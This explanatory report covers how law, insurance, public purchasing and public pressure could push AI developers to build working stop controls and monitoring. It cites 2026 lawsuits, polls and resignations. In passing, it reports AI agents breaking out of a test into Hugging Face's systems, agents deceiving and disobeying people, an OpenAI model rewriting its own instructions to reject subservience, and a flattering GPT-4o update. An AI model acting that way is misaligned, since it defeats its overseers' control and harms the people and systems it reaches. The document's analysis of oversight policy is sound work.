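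The fines could be tiny or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. But the court could count each misleading statement as a violation. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh because the courts counted more than 100,000 brochures and other communications separately.

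The court orders Bonta is seeking would have more effect on design. He wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, give up any profits it made from them and remove the danger to the public. A judge might order the company to run its monitors during every dangerous test. That would amount to a design rule for a single developer, written by a judge with no special knowledge of AI. In early December the case was still in its first weeks, and the court had not ruled on any of these claims.

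At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm that they say ChatGPT did to its users, Boone reports. Florida's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Those cases are mostly about what a chatbot says to people, so they will probably do more for child protection than for stop controls.

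### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Two weeks later it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

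On 26 October, the day Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. It had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies but wouldn't name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The subpoenas run to 50 pages for each company and ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

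The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It normally negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an order it had accepted in 2012. An order that required OpenAI or Anthropic to keep specified safeguards on internal tests could therefore have more force than any of their voluntary commitments.

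Both the California suit and the FTC inquiry depend heavily on what companies told the public, so lawyers may advise companies to promise less. A developer that publishes nothing is harder to accuse of deception than one that publishes a detailed promise about monitoring, which prosecutors can compare with its conduct. State laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks prevent complete silence, but they don't stop a company from writing a vague framework.

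### Insurance as private regulation

An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a good reason to care how the agent works. It can adjust the premium, inspect the developer's logs, or refuse to cover payments above a certain size. If narrow permissions cost a firm $300,000 a year and lower its premium by $500,000, the firm will adopt them even if no law requires it.

After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. Thousands of companies then added a second step, such as a code sent to a phone. The insurers were enforcing a design rule that they could revise at the next renewal without new legislation.

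Insurance also makes people less careful because somebody else will pay if things go wrong, which economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. The insurer can make the customer pay part of each loss, set premiums to match each customer's own risk, monitor customers, or refuse a claim if the customer broke the terms. It can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Critics respond that insurers have sometimes set premiums too low in order to win business, or encouraged customers to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide damaging information.

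Trout concludes that insurance improves safety most where other pressures are weak. If an agent empties its own customer's account, the customer can complain or leave, so an insurer adds little. Insurance could help more with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers don't punish the developer for the risk beforehand, managers tend to underestimate it, and the developer couldn't pay the damages.

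Compulsory insurance would deal with that last problem. A firm with $100 million that faces a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion accident stands to lose only $10 million on average. If the law required it to insure against the whole amount, the premium would have to be at least $100 million. A firm that could prevent the accident with $10 million of controls would build them if they lowered the premium by more than that. But if the insurer can't tell whether the controls work, it will charge careful and careless firms about the same, and firms won't save money by building them.

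#### What insurers cover in 2026

Many insurers have responded to AI by trying not to cover it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. One of their worries was that a single faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, which would be harder to cover than losses that usually happen separately, such as house fires. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI.

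A business whose policy has such an exclusion bears more of the risk of using an agent, which may make it more careful. But the exclusion does not help the business choose safeguards or give it a discount for having them.

Specialist insurers offer some cover. One policy sold at Lloyd's of London since 2025 pays if an AI tool performs much worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. Trout works for that company, which would benefit if lawmakers adopted his ideas, though he says it did not pay for his research. These policies mostly suit ordinary business losses, whereas his argument is strongest for catastrophes.

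#### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required nuclear operators to insure against catastrophe since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private companies to build reactors. The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of cover for damage to the public. If an accident costs more than that, every other operator has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Claims go to the operator's insurance even if a supplier was at fault, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue.

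This arrangement makes each operator pay for its competitors' accidents, which gives them all a reason to watch one another. Operators also insure their own plants through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual requires them to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an inspection body the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident, and charges better-run plants less. Arbel cites the institute as evidence that an industry can develop a safety culture before regulators write the norms down.

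Trout proposes a similar scheme for AI, in which lawmakers would require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised mutual. As a monopoly, the mutual would face no competition pushing its premiums too low. Developers could not use a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the one company it covers, because the company would only be paying itself. Trout thinks a broad requirement that let every firm buy limited cover for routine risks would be much worse.

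Insurers had almost no record of reactor accidents when they started covering nuclear plants, and they have kept covering them ever since, paying about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island. This is evidence against the usual objection that nobody can set a price for a catastrophe that has never happened. A premium can be inexact and still reward a careful firm, as long as it is lower than a careless firm's.

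The nuclear comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that American reactors also need a licence from a federal regulator whose inspectors work at the plants, so it is hard to tell how much insurers have contributed to their safety record. Reactors have had both insurance and regulation for decades, which partly answers the fear that insurance will crowd out regulation, but the precedent doesn't show that insurance works on its own. The second weakness is the limit on cover. Estimates of the cost of the Fukushima accident run to well over $100 billion, many times what the American system could pay. Above $16 billion, operators owe nothing unless Congress acts, so they have no financial reason to make a very large accident smaller. An AI scheme with a similar limit would repeat A's problem with the extra safeguard on a larger scale.

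### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

A government can also reward companies for making AI controllable. Scherer proposed a new agency that would run a voluntary program to certify AI systems as safe and open to human control. Anyone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while the makers, sellers and operators of an uncertified one would face strict liability.

Suppose an agent causes $20 million of harm a year even with good controls, and victims can prove negligence in 40 percent of cases, measured by value. Its developer would pay $20 million without certification and $8 million with it, so certification is worth $12 million a year. A firm with no money to pay damages gains much less. Scherer's proposal would partly solve this by letting victims of an uncertified system collect full damages from any company in the chain. A large business would then hesitate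 to buy an uncertified agent from a start-up, because it might have to pay for the start-up's mistakes.

Scherer's rules would also have applied to tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Developers could test uncertified systems without facing strict liability, but only in a closed environment that met the agency's rules, which might ban tests on networked computers. A developer whose agents reached the internet could therefore lose this protection, which would give it a financial reason to check its sandbox before testing.

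The main objection is that the agency may certify a system that isn't safe, and victims would then find it harder to win compensation. Scherer replies that they could still sue for negligence. If every company responsible had gone bankrupt, a public fund would pay them. The fund would help victims but wouldn't make developers more careful, so the scheme still depends on good tests.

### Tax credits and public purchasing

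Arbel's "catalytic regulation" is a set of rewards meant to suit a Congress that dislikes mandates. One reward is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the American credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. He argues that leading developers have plenty of money but don't spend it on safety. OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured, but by his account gave the team only 1 or 2 percent.

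Companies could relabel ordinary research as safety research to claim the credit, particularly since many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. Arbel replies that he and a co-author have designed audits to prevent this. He adds that developers already have such strong reasons to improve capability that a modest subsidy wouldn't be worth the embarrassment of cheating. But companies do claim research credits for doubtful projects, so preventing abuse would depend more on the audits than on fear of embarrassment. The credit also has to be large enough. Skipping controls was worth an extra $10 million to A, the full cost of the controls, so A would still make more money by skipping them if the credit covered only half that cost.

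Arbel also proposes using prestige as an incentive, including a presidential medal for safety research. He cites a voluntary government safety scheme that rewards workplaces with a flag and a public listing, and says its members have about half the injuries typical of their industries. This is weak evidence that the flag prevents injuries, because workplaces generally need a good safety record to join.

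Purchasing looks more promising. In the two-firm example, a government could change the outcome by moving a little over $10 million of business from a careless firm to a careful rival. In the mid-1980s the American government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver airbags, when hardly any American cars had them. The order gave Ford a reason to build airbags before the law required them.

Arbel suggests giving companies with good safety records priority for federal contracts and faster security clearances. Private buyers could receive a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent for using certified AI, which would also influence foreign developers that want American customers. But a government doesn't always want the most restrained product. Arbel cites a recent dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War to show how much federal contracts matter, but the department was objecting to limits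 that Anthropic wanted to keep on military use of its models. Published purchasing criteria would make it harder for officials to favor companies they like, though the same officials write the criteria.

### Registration and licensed private regulators

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a system that would involve buyers more directly. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose what they knew about each model's abilities and risks. Businesses that bought a model without checking its registration would face penalties, as employers do if they don't check whether a new employee may legally work. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and businesses would have to stop using the model. New York and Illinois plan to register large developers, but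 Hadfield's proposal would require a register of models that software could check, perhaps every time a business used a model.

The register couldn't switch off a copy that a criminal had downloaded. A shutdown could also harm innocent users, since thousands of businesses might lose a tool they relied on in the middle of the day. A government would need to plan for that, just as the developer of the invoice agent has to plan for half-finished payments.

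Hadfield also wants a market in regulation. The government would set a target, such as agents that obey a stop command 99.9 percent of the time, and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find the cheapest method that worked. One might use surprise drills and another mathematical proofs. This could bring more money and expertise into testing than a government agency could afford.

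As with licensed private testers, developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid private agencies to rate their mortgage bonds and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. Many top-rated bonds turned out to be nearly worthless. Supporters of regulatory markets reply that the government would measure each regulator's results and cancel the licence of any that fell short. This could work for invoice agents, because thousands of wrong payments would soon expose a lax regulator. It is much less reassuring for catastrophes, because a careless regulator might have a perfect record until one happened.

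## How does public pressure reach the people who design AI?

A legislature would have to create Hadfield's register, Scherer's certificates and Arbel's tax credits, and lawmakers seldom act on a problem that their voters ignore. Most Americans say they want people to stay in control of AI, but few choose candidates based on it, and much of the anger about AI that reaches politicians is about electricity bills. Customers and employees can put pressure on a developer more directly.

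### What people tell pollsters

In late September 2026 AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Sixty-four percent called it too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say this, although 76 percent of Democrats thought development was too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

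People can easily call any goal important in a poll, so comparing ratings across goals is more useful. Only about half the respondents rated promoting innovation as highly, and slightly fewer gave that rating to competing with China, a common argument against regulation.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, reports that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent "very" concerned and 35 percent "somewhat" concerned. The figure was much lower when The Argument, an online magazine, asked a more demanding question. In its poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The break-in at Hugging Face happened between the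 two polls, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

Quinnipiac also asked about trade-offs, and 86 percent of respondents would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81 percent considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 percent put innovation first. These answers are better evidence of what people want because the questions mentioned a drawback, though respondents didn't have to experience it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow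 AI development but not stop it.

People also worry more about misuse than about AI escaping control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about autonomous agents. A politician who followed these answers might put more effort into catching criminals than into requiring stop controls.

The events of September 2026 don't seem to have changed overall public opinion on the pace of AI much. In February, 63 percent of adults already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71 percent in early May. The pollsters offered different answer choices, so small differences between their results mean little.

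However, liberals and conservatives may be moving apart on this issue. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. Now 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives are, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A growing gap would make a federal law harder to pass, because such laws usually need votes from both parties.

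In a survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous (*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*). Governments in the more excited countries probably have less to gain politically from requiring controls, which could make an international agreement like Britain's proposed Manchester Compact harder to negotiate.

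### How many people vote on it?

The Argument also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6 percent named AI. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and did name AI. Some of those who left AI out may have doubted that their vote would help, since 39 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

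Senior congressional staff didn't expect AI to matter much to voters in the November midterm elections either. In Punchbowl News' spring 2026 survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93 percent listed the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while six percent listed AI or data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

AI drove few people's votes in the 2026 midterm election. Before the election, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). In an NBC poll, 3 percent chose AI data centres (Reason,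 *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

But over half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The two results are compatible, because few people will choose data centres over the economy if they can name only one issue, but many will say data centres mattered if asked directly. The direct question probably exaggerates their importance by reminding people of something they might not have considered in the voting booth, while the single-choice question probably understates it, because somebody angry about an electricity bill may answer "the economy".

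An issue that decides few votes can still worry a politician if nearly all of them go the same way. If 1 percent of voters switch from one candidate to the other because of AI, the gap between the candidates changes by 2 points, which can decide a close race. Buchanan's 1 percent doesn't show that such a switch happened, since many of those people would have voted the same way anyway.

### From a vote to a stop button

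Voters who want human control over AI depend on several other people to change a product. A candidate has to take up the issue and win, a legislature has to turn it into a rule, and a company has to decide what the rule requires of its engineers. The demand can weaken at every stage. For example, Californians might ask for AI that people can stop and get a law that makes developers publish a safety framework, which developers might do without changing how users stop their products.

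Companies also spend money to influence the process. Mills reports that Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support when it started in August 2025, and that its affiliated groups backed candidates from both parties. Such spending can discourage politicians from proposing rules even if it never changes an election result. This deterrent may have weakened in 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories, and that Democrats won control of Congress.

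Voters seem to have had more influence on state politicians than on the president. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) notes that the Republican governors of Florida and Utah were pursuing state rules despite Trump's opposition to regulation. A state rule can change a design if a company finds it easier to sell one version everywhere.

### What opposition to data centres can achieve

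Local voters have been much more successful against data centres. In November they decided 41 ballot measures on the subject, and Mills reports that opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

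People who oppose AI data centres mostly do so for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone can stop an AI agent. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March, 65 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community. Electricity costs were the most common reason, at 72 percent, followed by water use at 64 percent, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent supported a new data centre nearby. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre would add $5 a month to respondents' energy bills, and to 12 percent if it would add $50.

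A company can respond to complaints about energy bills by paying some of those bills. Rugaber and colleagues report that, on the day of the White House accord, Trump said the technology executives had agreed to give local schools more money or take steps to reduce energy costs. This is a reasonable response to residents' demands, but it does not make AI systems more controllable.

Blocking data centres might slow AI by making computing power scarcer. The effect is hard to predict, partly because companies can build elsewhere. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan also says that better methods have improved models more than extra computing has in recent years. Monitoring also uses computing power, so a developer that ran short might cut back on monitoring before it gave up a training run.

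Buchanan's focus groups suggest that some of the opposition to data centres goes beyond bills. Participants called the centres "soulless", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry mainly because the world seemed to be changing too fast and slipping out of their control. A politician could direct that feeling towards rules on AI itself, but so far voting against a data centre has been much easier.

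Fear for jobs can have a similar effect. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the motorway all day and night. Retraining or limits on layoffs would address that fear without changing how anyone designs AI. But some job protections also preserve human oversight. In 2023 the Teamsters union backed a California bill that would have required a trained person in every heavy driverless truck. The legislature passed it by a large majority, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

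### What customers ask for

Customers can get a company to change a product within weeks if they dislike something they can see. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that would take frequent pictures of the screen that users could search later. Users and security researchers objected that this would create a detailed record that thieves could steal. Less than three weeks later, without an order from any regulator, Microsoft said the feature would stay off unless the user turned it on, and then it postponed the release.

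Recall was easy to criticize because anyone could understand what it did. A buyer comparing two invoice agents can't see whether the stop control will work in an emergency. In an afternoon's trial, an agent that asks for permission sixty times will also seem much worse than one that pays the bills without asking. Customers could reward the safer firm in the example of A and B, but here they would probably choose the less safe one. Experienced users of Claude Code already let it do more without approval.

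Customers can press a developer to fix a model, but they can also resist its withdrawal. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days after users complained that the model flattered them absurdly. That August it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, and so many users objected that it quickly brought the old one back for paying customers. Some had become attached to GPT-4o's personality. A company that found a serious fault in a popular model might face the same complaints when it tried to switch the model off, although nothing suggests that GPT-4o was uncontrollable.

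Business customers have better reasons to want controllable AI, because they may have to pay for an agent's mistakes. They can also afford to test an agent's stop control before they buy.

### Employees who object

Employees are closest to the design, and some can change it themselves. An engineer can refuse to launch an agent without a working stop control, or persuade a manager to pay for one. Outsiders rarely hear about these arguments when the engineer wins, so the public record is mainly about employees who lost the argument and then resigned.

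In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

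On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Leaving can put pressure on a company, because few people have the skills to replace those who go, and former employees can speak more freely. But it also means losing the employees most likely to object internally, and those who remain will make the next decision about whether to stop a test, like the one at OpenAI in June. Leaving probably does more good when managers ignore an employee's warnings than when the employee has the authority to halt a test.

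Staff who stay can also have influence. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that anyone could safely release their companies' strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). Some thought engineers could fix the problem, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, but Anthropic pointed out that this doesn't make a model safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are good evidence of that. Six days after the article, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. Staff fears may well have contributed to that decision, but no public evidence proves it.

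Employees can win a concession and later lose it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

Employees don't always push for more oversight. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which had a duty to put humanity's interests ahead of profit, fired Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many employees owned shares and so had a financial stake in the company's success.

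Disclosure has had clearer results than resignation alone. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between keeping their shares and keeping the right to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped these terms within about a week. Former employees then campaigned for a legal right to warn the public about AI risks, and California's SB 53 now protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. This protection makes it harder for a company to hide the fact that a safeguard is missing, though it doesn't require the company to have any safeguards.

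### Investors and campaigners

Investors seem to have tolerated Anthropic's six-week training delay. The company sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December, four days after the company announced the delay, they stood about 45 percent above the offer price, Fortune reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Too much else affected the price that week for the rise to show that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't abandon the company over it. They might react differently to a year-long delay.

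A pension fund that owns a small part of almost every large company has a reason to care about the harm AI does to outsiders, because an agent that damages a hospital chain or a bank reduces the value of the fund's other shares. An investor who owns only Anthropic shares has little reason to care about such harm. Pension funds could ask AI developers for evidence that their stop controls work, although they would have the same trouble as regulators in judging that evidence.

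Campaigners have mostly tried to persuade companies and lawmakers directly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every developer to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer paused. The letter did make the danger of AI a respectable subject for newspapers and politicians, which may have helped later efforts.

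Some protesters made more limited demands. In September 2025, one protester went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office and asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did. Hassabis said something similar four months later, but he may already have held that view, and the statement committed him to very little.

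ControlAI, the group behind the plan for a 20-year ban on superintelligence, has focused on meeting lawmakers individually. By December 2025 it had persuaded about 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules for the most powerful AI. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill, but Burnham's government wants to agree on international principles first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). ControlAI's campaign has probably made it easier for politicians to support such a law, though it has not yet led to one.

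### September 2026 as a test

September 2026 was close to an ideal test of public pressure. The public had recently learned that AI agents had broken into real systems on several occasions. The Week describes reports of agents disobeying and deceiving people, including an OpenAI model that rewrote its own instructions to say it had no "obligation to be subservient". Researchers warned of extinction, and leading executives called for a slowdown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks very serious. Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

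Trump called the warnings a "HOAX", The Week reports. But on 29 September he signed the voluntary accord with six companies. Congress passed no law, and in early October the White House still showed little interest in regulation, according to *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026).

Several things changed during these months, and each has more than one plausible cause.

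| Change | Sign of public pressure | Other likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI improves its monitoring after July | State officials were asking questions by late August | The break-in itself |
| OpenAI halts a model's rollout, 28 September | Altman spoke the next day of avoiding public "anxiety" | Its own safety concerns about the model |
| White House accord, 29 September | The meeting was meant to address Americans' fears, five weeks before an election | Companies had already promised many of the steps |
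| Anthropic delays training, announced 30 November | It followed months of public alarm | Amodei was already arguing for a slowdown |

The accord is the easiest of these to attribute to public pressure. Trump had shown little interest in restraining the companies and promised that same day not to limit AI development, so he probably wouldn't have held the meeting if voters had been calm. The monitoring is harder to attribute to the public because OpenAI had a strong reason to repair it as soon as it discovered what its agents had done, though outside attention may have made the company move faster and tell people more.

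The accord is also an example of how pressure can produce a gesture. It let the president and the companies show that they had responded, but gave nobody the power to punish a company for breaking it. A voter who heard about external auditors and board committees could easily have concluded that the government had dealt with the problem. However, the White House published deadlines for the accord on 3 December, a month after the election, when it could easily have forgotten the accord if it had been purely an election gesture.

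### When attention turns into law

Public alarm usually fades. In his 1972 article *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described how people discover a problem with shock and enthusiasm, realise how much it would cost to solve, lose interest and move on. The AI polls suggest that opinion may be steadier than attention. Roughly the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in February as in September, but the attention they paid to it rose and may soon fall again.

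Research on lawmaking suggests that a short burst of public attention can be enough to change policy if somebody has already prepared a proposal. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that major changes happen when a recognised problem coincides with a workable proposal and politicians willing to act. Such moments pass quickly, so the proposal usually has to be written beforehand. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) found that sudden events such as oil spills and earthquakes have more effect on what governments do when organised groups are ready to use them.

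The Exxon Valdez spill is one of the best examples of a disaster getting a stalled bill passed. Congress had argued about oil-spill bills since the mid-1970s without agreeing on one. In March 1989 the tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and 17 months later the Oil Pollution Act became law. The act made shipowners pay more for spills and changed how tankers were designed. New tankers had to have double hulls, and older single-hulled ships had until as late as 2015 to leave American waters. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 also grew out of bills that were already in Congress when poisonings and birth defects got them passed.

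In September 2026, AI was recognised as a problem and there were plenty of proposals for addressing it, including a ban on superintelligence, mandatory federal review and Amodei's plan for licensed testing. But the president was unwilling to sign any of them into law, and their supporters disagreed, so lawmakers had no single bill to support together. A ready proposal is therefore not enough to get a law passed, though it may determine the law's content once politicians want to act.

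The new Congress takes office in January 2027 with Democrats in control, but Trump can still veto its bills. If another serious incident makes him or enough Republicans change their minds, lawmakers in a hurry will probably start with an existing text. The easiest to copy is probably California's SB 53, which doesn't require a stop control.
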